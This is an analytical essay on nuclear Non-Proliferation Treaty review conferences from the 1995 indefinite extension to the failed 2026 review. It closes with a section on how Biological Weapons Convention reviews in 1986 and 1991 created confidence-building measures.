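Several governments dissociated themselves from the extension as soon as it was adopted. According to the United Nations record, Malaysia's delegate said that the extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference". Nigeria and Egypt said they could not support it, and Syria rejected both the extension and the resolution unless Israel joined the treaty.

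### What each text contained

Before 1995, the meetings that prepared a review conference dealt mainly with procedure. Under Decision 1, in the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Decisions and resolution adopted by the Conference* (1995), these meetings would also consider ways to promote the treaty's "full implementation" and make recommendations to the conference. The parties could add a fourth meeting in the year of the conference. Each of the three main committees could set up smaller bodies for particular issues. Review conferences would "look forward as well as back", judging how states had performed and identifying where they should make further progress.

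Decision 2 covers seven subjects: universal membership, non-proliferation, disarmament, nuclear-weapon-free zones, security assurances, safeguards and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). The disarmament section has a three-part programme of action. The parties were to complete a test ban by 1996 and immediately begin negotiating a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states were to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

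Decision 3 made the treaty permanent, without legal conditions.

According to a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the resolution on the Middle East called on states in the region to take "practical steps" towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. It also urged states outside the treaty to join and accept full inspections. It had neither a deadline nor a procedure for follow-up. Egypt's delegate described it as directed "first and foremost" at Israel, while Jordan's regretted that it did not make a clear call on Israel.

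| Subject | What many non-drafting states wanted | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Twenty-five-year periods that a majority could end | Indefinite |
| Disarmament | Specific steps with deadlines | A programme of action with one deadline, for the test ban |
| Testing before the ban | A halt until the ban was in force | "Utmost restraint" |
| Fissile material | A ban that included existing stocks | Negotiations on a production ban, with stocks left unclear |
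| Security assurances | A legally binding guarantee | "Further steps", which could include one |
| Israel | A call by name to join | A call to non-parties without naming any |
| Review process | Closer scrutiny between conferences | Longer preparatory meetings, covering substance as well as procedure |

Non-drafting states came closest to their original aims on the review process, which required little of the nuclear-weapon states. The Acronym Institute attributes most of the weakening of their other proposals to particular governments. Mexico's insistence and heavy pressure on France secured the 1996 date, but France and China reduced Mexico's demand for a halt to testing to a promise of restraint. British officials later said everyone had understood that this allowed China to go on testing. South Africa's first draft would have placed nuclear material released from military use under international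 inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states changed this to inspection "as soon as practicable" under voluntary agreements.

The nuclear-weapon states also made concessions. The Western ones tried and failed to keep out the reference to "eliminating" nuclear weapons. However, the Acronym Institute pointed out that calling elimination an "ultimate" goal could mean either that it was the most important goal or that states would reach it only at the very end, perhaps never.

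Some of the package served the drafting states and their allies. Under Decision 2, new contracts to supply nuclear material and equipment should go only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The conference also backed better detection of undeclared activities and tied the right to peaceful nuclear energy to a state's non-proliferation duties. Iran had wanted looser rules on nuclear trade but had little support even among non-aligned states. The supply rules did help treaty parties in one respect, because they were meant to deny India, Israel and Pakistan nuclear trade they had been able to pursue without joining.

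### How much leverage did non-drafting states have?

The Acronym Institute estimated that without the accompanying decisions up to a third of the parties might have refused to go along with indefinite extension. A third would be about 59 states, which is plausible given that 67 had not signed Canada's text. Rauf and Johnson give the same estimate, but not independently, since Rebecca Johnson represented the Acronym Institute at the conference and wrote its report. Dhanapala is also sure that the parties would never have agreed without a vote if there had been no package.

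These states could not have stopped the extension, so their leverage came from the damage open opposition would have done to the treaty. The Acronym Institute thought that a permanent extension by majority vote would have been legally sound but might quickly have become "politically undone". China had called publicly for consensus, and the other nuclear-weapon states also preferred a united decision if they could get one without conceding too much. Iran's delegate said that support for permanence had often come with reservations, and that these reservations had forced more serious negotiations.

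The leading critics could have applied more pressure by threatening to leave the treaty, but they did not. Malaysia told the conference that it remained committed to the NPT, and Nigeria called the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation. Both governments believed the treaty protected them. The nuclear-weapon states therefore had good reason to expect the dissenters to stay even if they lost a vote, which limited the concessions worth making to avoid one.

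Ample evidence shows that powerful states pressed the others. Dhanapala and Rydell report that Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, said after the conference that "of course pressure was applied". Iran's delegate complained that the nuclear powers and their allies had sought support "by any means possible". The Japan Times' *NPT facing uncertain future* (2000), a hostile opinion column written from New Delhi, claims that states were "enticed, badgered, bullied, bribed, suborned or simply persuaded". The column is weak evidence on its own, because India had rejected the treaty from the start and the column cites no specific cases. Onderco provides better evidence, describing European governments using diplomatic protests, threats and inducements on third countries, often in coordination with Washington.

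It is harder to say how many votes this changed. Rauf and Johnson write that the conference showed power politics at work on a vital security question. Yet they argue that most states had decided for their own reasons that they needed the treaty, and that the constant lobbying irritated governments that already supported extension. Rauf had served on the Canadian delegation, which ran part of the campaign, and may have been inclined to stress persuasion over pressure. His article also records that in January 1995 Canada thought indefinite extension was still short of a majority and gaining support too slowly. Canada then drew up a list of 74 states to lobby, of which 28 were undecided and 19 leaned against. By the first week of the conference, a clear majority supported indefinite extension. The timing suggests that the campaign mattered, but does not show whether it won votes through arguments,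 favours or threats.

Onderco rejects a purely coercive explanation, because the United States could not have forced every opponent to give in. In his account, it succeeded by working through the Europeans, South Africa and Egypt, all of whom had influence of their own. South Africa's role as a voice for non-drafting states is less clear, because it backed permanence after an American approach at the highest level, and its support helped to split the non-aligned opposition. But the principles were not simply an American product. The nuclear-weapon states spent two weeks trying to weaken them, which they would hardly have done to their own text. South Africa's delegate told the conference that his government wanted "checks and balances" because it shared the criticism that the treaty was unequal.

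Egypt gained something more specific because it had a demand that Washington could partly meet and waited until the rest of the deal was almost complete. Small states with more general complaints about disarmament did not have similar leverage.

The campaign by the nuclear-weapon states and their allies determined how long the treaty would last. The critics' remaining influence came from their ability to spoil the conference, and they used it to improve the terms of the extension. Rauf and Johnson report that most non-aligned leaders expected the treaty to be made permanent and saw the South African proposal as their only hope of leverage.

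### What they gave up

Dhanapala admits in his book with Rydell that he had personally preferred the rolling twenty-five-year extension. Like many non-aligned governments, he thought the possibility of losing the treaty would encourage the nuclear-weapon states to meet their obligations under it. As president of the conference, he looked to the review process to provide that encouragement instead.

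The threat to end the treaty, which non-drafting states lost in 1995, was weaker than it can seem. Ending the treaty in 2020 would have required a majority of the parties to vote away their own protection against neighbours acquiring nuclear weapons. Few governments would have wanted that, and the nuclear-weapon states would have known it. The deadline itself was probably more useful to non-drafting states. The approach of the 1995 decision had helped to produce movement on the test ban and a new Security Council resolution before the conference began. Another fixed date would have given the nuclear-weapon states a reason to seek votes again. Review conferences also come at fixed intervals, but the treaty continues whether or not they succeed.

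The conference still had to complete its ordinary review of the treaty, and on 12 May it failed to agree on a final declaration. Work in the disarmament committee had gone badly from the start, partly because governments had moved their senior diplomats into Dhanapala's private talks. Rauf and Johnson report that some Western states, especially Britain and France, were satisfied with the extension and reluctant to compromise further. Non-aligned leaders resented the pressure they had been under. Both sides rejected a suggestion to copy the disarmament language that everyone had accepted in Decision 2 the day before.

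Western states as well as the non-aligned put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. According to the Acronym Institute, Sweden and Ireland had already called for a timetable for disarmament. Once the extension was assured, Canada, Australia and Japan joined the Western states pressing the United States, Britain and France to accept criticism of their record and a programme for the future. The nuclear-weapon states did not give in to them either.

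Lack of time and poor chairing contributed to the failure, and states find it harder to accept a verdict on their past conduct than a list of future aims. Even so, the nuclear-weapon states had agreed to a programme of action while they still wanted the other parties' acquiescence, and a day later they would not agree to clear steps or a timetable, even when their own allies asked. Because of the failure, non-drafting states also lost some agreements that other committees had reached on nuclear safety, waste and the transport of radioactive material. The conference attached the committees' reports to its records, but the reports lacked the authority of a final declaration.

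## Were the 1995 promises kept, and why have NPT reviews failed since 2010?

The 1995 package included four promises specific enough to check: a test-ban treaty by 1996, immediate talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons, further cuts in nuclear arsenals, and practical steps towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. They cut arsenals for about twenty years and then largely stopped. They made very little progress on the fissile material talks or the Middle East zone.

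### The test ban and the fissile material treaty

Negotiators met the 1996 deadline for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) only by getting around India's veto. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates arms treaties, works by consensus, and India blocked its approval of the text. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where a large majority voted for it in September 1996.

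The CTBT enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The 2010 review text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, recorded that 35 had done so and welcomed statements from Indonesia and the United States that they intended to ratify. Indonesia ratified in 2012. The United States never did, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, so the count is back at 35. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) names China, Russia and the United States among the nine holdouts.

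The 1995 decision asked only that the treaty be finished, so the nuclear-weapon states can argue that they kept their promise. The treaty has also had a practical effect. France and China held their last declared tests in 1996, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced one since. But that restraint is now less secure. The United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, which China denies, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

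Talks on fissile material have barely started. The Conference on Disarmament set up a negotiating committee in 1998, which met for a few weeks. In 2009 the members agreed on a new programme of work, but Pakistan, which fears that a ban would preserve India's lead in material for bombs, stopped them from carrying it out. The NPT parties had promised each other negotiations in a body where Pakistan, which has never joined the treaty, could block them.

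### Arsenals and the Middle East

SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, counted 12,241 warheads in nine countries in January 2025, according to Geo News. Most estimates for 1995 are well over 30,000. The United States and Russia made nearly all of the cuts, either under treaties with each other or by their own decisions, so NPT reviews probably deserve little of the credit.

*Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan 2026), by the director of SIPRI's work on weapons of mass destruction, reports that nuclear reductions have stagnated over the past decade and that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

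The remaining Arab states joined the NPT by 1997, which left Israel as the only country in the Middle East outside it. The parties named Israel in their 2000 final document, which the Arab states had failed to get them to do in 1995. In 2010 they agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place. The United Nations has held yearly meetings on the zone since 2019, without Israel or the United States.

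*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) concludes that none of the resolution's requirements has been met in thirty-one years. Rauf, who served on Canada's delegation in 1995, describes the resolution as essential to winning Arab acceptance of a permanent treaty. The region has since moved further from the resolution's aims. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and attacked again in early 2026, although the facilities were under international inspection.

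### New promises in 2000 and 2010

The preparatory meetings that the 1995 package had strengthened soon struggled to reach agreement. According to ACRONYM, the chair of the 1997 meeting could only issue a summary of common ground in his own name. The 1998 meeting agreed only on basic procedure. In 1999 delegations objected to at least half the paragraphs of the chair's revised paper. ACRONYM wrote that the nuclear-weapon states "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and were resisting any new way to press them on disarmament.

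The 2000 review was therefore a surprise. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states, and the parties adopted thirteen practical steps on disarmament. The best known is the nuclear-weapon states' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This was stronger than the 1995 text, which had called elimination an "ultimate" goal. Other steps included early entry into force of the CTBT, a fissile material treaty within five years, regular national reports and irreversible cuts.

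One step called on the United States and Russia to bring START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, into force and to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and Russia then declared itself no longer bound by START II.

At the 2005 review, the parties could not agree on whether to discuss these promises. The Bush administration rejected parts of the 2000 agreement and did not want the agenda to refer to it. By contesting the agenda, the United States, which had helped draft the treaty, found that it could avoid a debate about its record. Egypt insisted on judging progress against earlier commitments, while Iran resisted attention to its own nuclear programme. The delegates spent more than half of the four weeks on procedure. The disarmament committee held only six formal meetings, according to its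 report, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Politics and Protection* (2005).

The atmosphere improved under President Obama, and in 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. Non-aligned states had pressed for deadlines, and an early draft would have had the nuclear-weapon states begin talks by 2011. In the final plan, the nuclear-weapon states promised to "promptly engage" on several subjects and to report to the 2014 preparatory meeting, which they did. Egypt, then chairing the Non-Aligned Movement, obtained the promise of a Middle East conference.

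When the nuclear-weapon states opposed a demand, it could end up in the text only as an opinion. For example, the president's accompanying assessment of how the treaty was working, which the parties did not adopt, says that "a majority of States parties believe" the legal framework for disarmament should include specified timelines, but it sets none.

In the following years, the James Martin Center and Reaching Critical Will each tracked what governments did about the 64 actions. Both found much more progress on inspections and peaceful uses of nuclear energy than on disarmament. The parties have not agreed on a substantive outcome since 2010, so that year's plan remains their latest common commitment.

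### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The 2015 conference failed over the meeting on the Middle East that the parties had promised for 2012. The final draft asked the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016, even if the states of the region had not agreed on an agenda. The United States refused. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) mentions only the American objection, but the *2017 NPT briefing book* (2017) from WILPF, a women's peace organisation, also blames Britain and Canada. WILPF adds that they acted on the objections of a state outside the treaty, meaning Israel.

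Britain and the United States had sponsored the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, and in return the Arab states had accepted the treaty's permanent extension. In 2015 the Arab states could complain that two of the resolution's sponsors were blocking the follow-up, but they could not take back the extension.

In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia alone blocked the text. It objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces had occupied. The parties did agree to set up a working group, open to all of them, on improving the review process. But the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference ended without adopting its chair's draft decision on these improvements, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

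### What the 2026 drafts lost

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations. Flatoff and Kimball report that 130 states attended. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), the credentials committee accepted the papers of 131 parties and received those of six more in the last two days. On these figures, roughly 55 to 60 of the treaty's 191 parties seem to have stayed away, compared with three of 178 in 1995.

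According to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026), Viet issued a "Draft Zero" on 6 May, in the second week, whereas delegates in 2022 did not get a comparable text until the final week. Viet told the closing meeting that he had put forward four versions, and the last has the UN symbol Rev.4. Flatoff and Kimball count five, which would be the total with Draft Zero included.

The first revision was slightly longer than Draft Zero, as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* noted, but the text shrank sharply in the last days. In *One Day To Go* (2026), Hassan Elbahtimy, who followed the conference in New York, counts 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision and 45 in the third. The table compares earlier wording with the final draft, using his analyses, Rauf's comparison of the last two versions and the United Nations account of the closing meeting.

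| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | A call to keep to the New START limits and negotiate a successor | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Preventing nuclear war | Agreed measures, including the lowest feasible levels of alert | Voluntary measures |
| Permanent extension | A statement that it does not imply permanent possession of nuclear weapons | Deleted |
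| Commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Reaffirmed | Recalled |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Maintained fully at all times | A general reference to emerging technologies |
| American weapons based in allied countries | A note that discussion was continuing | Deleted |
| North Korea | A call for denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula | Deleted |
| Zaporizhzhia | The international safety principles for the plant | General wording on attacks on nuclear facilities |

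Russia objected to the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, which South Korea, Japan and several European governments were unhappy to lose. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove any disarmament language that committed them to specific action. They write for a journal that favours arms control, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account. The UN summary confirms the deletions but does not identify who asked for them.

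The five agreed on little else. The United States complained about China's growing arsenal, and China replied that the United States was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Rauf also writes that Russia asked to replace the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons with "ultimate and complete elimination". This would have restored the qualifier that the parties left out of the undertaking in 2000.

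Non-nuclear states did save some language on nuclear tests. The United States tried to remove support for the CTBT, but the great majority of parties refused, and the final draft still stressed that nuclear-weapon states need to ratify the treaty and keep to their moratoriums on testing. However, Rauf reports that a sentence recognising a norm against testing was dropped after Russia and others opposed it. Divisions among the nuclear-weapon states probably helped the non-nuclear states. Britain and France have ratified the CTBT, and France persuaded the Americans to endorse talks on detecting tests of any size.

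### The duty to discuss national reports

The part of the text on the review process had the most practical value for non-drafting states. Nuclear-weapon states have submitted national reports before, but other parties have had no agreed procedure for questioning them. One working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) contains a request that nuclear-weapon states publish their nuclear doctrines and report on their progress in 2028.

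Viet's third revision went further. It would have required each of the five to discuss its report at a separate session during every review conference, and allowed other parties to send questions in advance through the UN disarmament office. Elbahtimy called this the most concrete element of the draft and noted that the five had been collectively reluctant to accept such a mechanism.

They weakened it within a day. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the final draft limited the duty to the next review cycle, dropped the word "interactive", and put the sessions in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks probably meant excluding international organisations and civil society. Smaller states could still have questioned the nuclear powers, but with fewer observers and no assurance that they could do so again after that cycle.

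### The last day

Only one paragraph of the final draft was still in brackets, meaning delegates had not agreed on it. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". An earlier draft had covered Iran's undeclared nuclear material and the attacks on its facilities at much greater length.

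The United States insisted on naming Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that Iran refused, and that it also objected to the removal of a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks. As a party to the NPT, Iran had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so naming it would have added no new duty, but would have singled it out for criticism while leaving out the states that had bombed it.

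Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made any opponents object in public. He chose not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral. Nobody formally blocked the text, and the United States said afterwards that it had been ready to accept the final draft.

The American delegate then proposed saving the paragraphs on the review process by moving them into a separate decision. Japan supported him, but Russia and China objected. China's delegate argued that the parties could not pick out part of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus, so the conference did not adopt even the weakened duty to discuss national reports. Chatham House reports that Iran helped to block this decision and that Viet had requested it, but the UN account attributes the proposal to the United States and names only Russia and China as opponents.

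The parties agreed to hold the next review conference in New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030. The Netherlands and other mostly Western states had suggested meeting in 2030 after only two preparatory sessions, arguing that this would be more efficient. Rauf thinks the real purpose was to reduce scrutiny of the nuclear-weapon states and their allies, though he offers no direct evidence. He is right, however, that the 1995 decision on review provides for three preparatory meetings. The proposal failed for lack of consensus.

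### Did permanence cost non-drafting states their leverage?

The nuclear-weapon states needed other parties' votes in 1995 to keep the treaty in force beyond its first term, and they have needed nothing comparable since. Many critics regard this as the main reason for what followed, and the timing gives them some support, because the nuclear-weapon states became less willing to make concessions as soon as they had the extension. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2010, Indonesia's foreign minister told the conference that the extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. By 2026 the nuclear-weapon states refused to keep that statement even in a non-binding text.

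Yet permanence does not explain well why conferences fail to agree. Two of the four reviews before 1995, those of 1980 and 1990, ended without an agreed outcome while the treaty still had an expiry date. Four of the six since then have also failed, but with so few cases the difference means little. Non-drafting states also obtained their strongest disarmament promise in 2000, five years after they had given up the vote on extension.

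Permanence better explains why states did not carry out what they agreed. After 2000 and 2010, the nuclear-weapon states faced no approaching date on which they would lose something they needed if they broke a promise. Even so, a vote in 2020 would have had limited influence. It could hardly have made Pakistan accept a fissile material treaty or Israel join the NPT, and the US Senate had rejected the CTBT in 1999, only four years after the 1995 bargain. The vote might have encouraged the United States and Russia to replace New START, or at least to avoid open disputes about their past commitments.

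### Consensus as a veto

The other common explanation is that any party can block the whole text over any dispute. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. Chatham House similarly argues that a review conference cannot be the main place to judge active crises.

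Successful reviews, however, also worked under the consensus rule. Chatham House's own example is 1985, when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union, the treaty's two main drafters, put their differences aside and helped to produce an agreed declaration. Consensus makes it easy for a quarrel to make a conference fail, but states still have to decide that the quarrel matters more to them than the agreement, as the United States did in 2015 and Russia did in 2022.

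One paragraph was also probably not the only obstacle to agreement in 2026. Wan argues that the explanation about Iran hid how weak the draft was, and that the draft itself covered up wide disagreement. Elbahtimy thinks several other disputes could have prevented its adoption, and he noticed that even the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to whether the parties adopted it.

In 2026 the equal veto favoured the governments that could most easily do without a text, because Viet had to remove whatever a determined opponent would not accept. Nuclear-weapon states could demand deletions and lose little if the conference failed, while most non-nuclear states wanted a document and had reason to accept a weaker one. Flatoff and Kimball quote Ireland's statement for the New Agenda Coalition that many non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility" and had expected more of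 it from the nuclear powers. None of those non-nuclear states appears to have threatened to block the draft for being weak on disarmament. Doing so would have lost them the promised discussion of national reports without gaining them any cuts in arsenals.

The veto sometimes protects non-drafting states too. It preserved the three preparatory meetings they won in 1995. It also prevents a later conference from formally cancelling the promises of 2000 and 2010, though it cannot make anyone keep them.

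Leaving regional disputes out of reviews would probably make agreement easier, as Goodman suggests, but it would be unfair to the Arab states. If the other parties now set the Middle East aside, they would keep the permanent extension but drop part of what they gave the Arab states in return for it.

Because the treaty is permanent, a failed review does little immediate harm to the nuclear-weapon states, and the consensus rule allows any one of them to cause that failure. Whether they do so depends mostly on their relations with each other and on how much they value the approval of the other parties. That would explain the agreements in 1985, 2000 and 2010 and the failures since.

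### Does a review need a final document?

Some people involved with the NPT think observers attach too much importance to a final text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations remain in force. WILPF wrote after 2015 that a failed review was "not a death sentence" for the treaty, which had survived others. *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), by British Pugwash, a group of scientists concerned with arms control, finds signs that should reassure those worried about the treaty's future.

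The 2026 conference did have some results. In a joint statement, 116 parties supported education on disarmament and non-proliferation. Wan describes constructive discussion of reporting by the five nuclear-weapon states and of ways to prevent accidental escalation, and some observers welcomed the direct contact between the five. NTI, with Kazakhstan and UNIDIR, used the conference to present recommendations on nuclear-weapon-free zones. Inspections of civilian nuclear plants continue even without a decision by a review conference.

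Elbahtimy calls the argument that the parties can do without a document "self-soothing". In his view, a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and the parties' continued acceptance and investment, as well as its wording. Three failures in a row show that the parties no longer agree even on what the NPT is for. The American delegate's closing remark, as Rauf reports it, supports him: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Nakamitsu told reporters the same day that non-proliferation and disarmament are "two sides of the same coin". *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British security think tank BASIC, also finds that parties increasingly read the treaty's linked obligations as separate.

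Elbahtimy has the stronger case where non-drafting states are concerned. The nuclear-weapon states can discuss risks among themselves in other meetings. For most other parties, an agreed text is the main way to turn a complaint into a commitment they can cite later. Even a good discussion produces no such commitment, and no shared interpretation of the treaty, unless the parties agree on a text.

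But this does not mean that the parties should have adopted the 2026 draft. By adopting it, they would all have agreed to a weaker position on disarmament than they did in the 2000 and 2010 texts. Because the draft failed, those texts remain the most recent ones agreed, and a non-nuclear state might reasonably prefer that. However, the parties also lost the only new tool on offer, a procedure for questioning nuclear-weapon states about their reports. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", though he had wanted an agreement for four weeks and was speaking just after the conference failed to reach one.

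### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Many non-nuclear states had looked for another forum long before 2026. The 2010 review expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and Norway, Mexico and Austria followed up with conferences on them in 2013 and 2014. In 2017 the UN General Assembly convened negotiations under rules that allowed decisions by vote. The nuclear-weapon states stayed away, and on 7 July 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans all its parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no separate category for states that already have them.

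This is still voice in Hirschman's terms, because the states that joined the new treaty have remained in the NPT. They took their demand to a forum where the nuclear-weapon states had no veto and wrote the rules themselves. Rauf counts 99 parties to the treaty, although that number probably includes states that have signed without ratifying.

But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined this one. According to Rauf, none of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states has attended a meeting of its parties, even as an observer. The nuclear powers, which could block a disarmament timetable inside the NPT, can therefore ignore one adopted outside it.

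The prohibition treaty has still had some influence on NPT reviews. Rauf reports that France resisted even a neutral statement that the treaty exists, and that the treaty's supporters kept one in the final 2026 draft. France's resistance suggests that it did not consider the treaty irrelevant. There is little sign that the treaty caused the recent failures, although critics have long warned that it would divide the NPT's members. The 2015 conference broke down two years before states adopted the treaty, and the decisive disputes in 2022 and 2026 were about Ukraine and Iran.

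## How did Biological Weapons Convention reviews add confidence-building measures?

At their 1986 review conference, the BWC's parties set up a yearly exchange of information that the treaty does not mention. They expanded it at the 1991 review conference, and neither step required an amendment. These confidence-building measures seem to be a success for review conferences, but they are a success for non-drafting states only if those states had a real part in designing them.

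### A ban without declarations or inspections

The BWC does not require its parties to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. Article V requires them to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto. No party had used Article VI by 1991. Suspicions of biological weapons work are also hard to settle, because much of the equipment and knowledge needed for a weapon is also used to make medicines and food.

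By the 1980s the United States was openly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, reviewed the two main charges in a paper for UNIDIR (1991). One concerned an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979, which killed 64 people according to the Soviet doctors in charge. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, while the United States blamed a leak of spores from an illegal weapons plant. The other, known as "yellow rain", was that the Soviet Union had been involved in making, supplying and using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Meselson considered this charge discredited. Every sample of the yellow material that scientists had properly examined under a microscope was full of pollen, and none had been shown to be anything other than bee droppings.

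The Americans were right about Sverdlovsk. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and a team led by Meselson later traced the deaths to an airborne leak from a military facility. But when the parties met in 1986, both disputes were still open and other governments had no independent way to check either story.

### The first four measures

The second review conference met in Geneva from 8 to 26 September 1986 under an Austrian president, Winfried Lang. According to a contemporary report, *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*, 63 of the 103 parties attended. By consensus, they agreed on four measures to prevent or reduce "the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts or suspicion" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology:

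- exchanging data on laboratories that handle high-risk biological materials;
- exchanging information on unusual outbreaks of disease;
- encouraging scientists to publish their research;
- promoting contacts between scientists.

The conference left the details of the exchange to scientific and technical experts from the parties, who met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987 to settle them. Nineteen states sent in returns that year.

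The first two measures closely match the issues in the Sverdlovsk dispute. In the version the parties adopted in 1991, reports on unusual outbreaks are particularly important when the cause is hard to determine or the disease occurs near a laboratory the state must declare. A Soviet government following these instructions in 1979 would have had to report the anthrax deaths promptly and explain them.

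Meselson credits the United States and the Soviet Union with "leading constructive roles" in reaching the 1986 agreements. He followed the subject closely and criticised both governments in the same paper, so he had no obvious reason to flatter them. But his remark does not show who drafted the four measures. The consensus rule made both states' consent essential even if neither wrote a proposal, and a superpower that merely dropped its objections could fairly be called constructive. His account establishes at most that the measures suited both treaty drafters, whose quarrel had created much of the need for them.

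### The forms agreed in 1991

The chairman's summary in the *Final Document* of the Third BWC Review Conference (1991) records that participation in the confidence-building measures "had not met the expectations of most States parties". The conference met from 9 to 27 September 1991 with 78 parties present, and Felix Calderon, a Peruvian diplomat, coordinated a group of technical experts who reviewed the proposals. The parties kept the four existing measures, revised some of them, and added declarations on biological defence, legislation, past programmes and vaccine plants. They also introduced a tick-box form for states with nothing to report. Returns are due at the United Nations by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year.

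| Measure | What a state declares | Main proposals in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Nil form | That it has nothing, or nothing new, to declare | Nigeria |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: name, location, funding, size and work | Kept from 1986; Britain supplied new wording |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence research: aims, budget, contractors, facilities, staff and publications | Canada; also the Soviet Union, France and a Latin American group |
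| B | Yearly figures on infectious diseases, and reports on unusual outbreaks | Kept from 1986; Germany redrafted it |
| C | Its policy on publishing biological research | Kept from 1986 |
| D | Planned conferences and opportunities for scientific exchange | Kept from 1986 |
| E | Whether it has laws or rules banning biological weapons and controlling trade in dangerous organisms | Britain; also the Latin American group |
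| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1 January 1946 | France |
| G | Plants making vaccines for people: name, location and diseases covered | Canada and Finland |

The Latin American group consisted of Chile, Panama, Peru and Venezuela.

### Who wrote the 1991 measures?

The conference papers show who wrote the proposals in 1991 much more clearly than Meselson's remark does for 1986. The index lists 37 proposals on Article V, under which the parties discussed confidence-building, verification and consultation. The United States or the Soviet Union submitted or co-sponsored four of them. Six came from non-aligned and other developing states, if China and Yugoslavia are included. The other 27 came from Canada and from Western, neutral and Eastern European states, including 11 from Britain and France.

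The wording of the forms supports the same conclusion as the count of papers, which does not by itself measure influence. Most of the declaration on biological defence repeats Canada's draft almost word for word. The conference made it stricter by also covering research on how dangerous organisms cause disease and private facilities that do a lot of defence work. Germany's text on outbreaks was also adopted almost unchanged. France had proposed that states declare what they had done before joining the treaty, but had left the starting date open. The final version goes back to 1946 and also covers the years after a state joined.

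Canada did less well on vaccines. It had wanted states to report on plants making animal as well as human vaccines, including their funding, floor area, containment and output, but the parties agreed to just three short questions about plants making human vaccines. Britain's draft on legislation had covered genetic engineering and the handling and transport of dangerous organisms, but the conference dropped these subjects.

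Neither drafting state got everything it wanted. The Soviet Union supported yearly declarations on defence research, which the parties adopted. But it also wanted to stop exchanging information on unusual outbreaks, arguing that the World Health Organization already held the data. The other parties kept the exchange, which was the measure most relevant to Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union also suggested that states declare military laboratories below the highest containment level and list all the organisms they worked with, but the final forms include only part of this. The United States asked for yearly reports on both laws and prosecutions, but the legislation form covers only laws.

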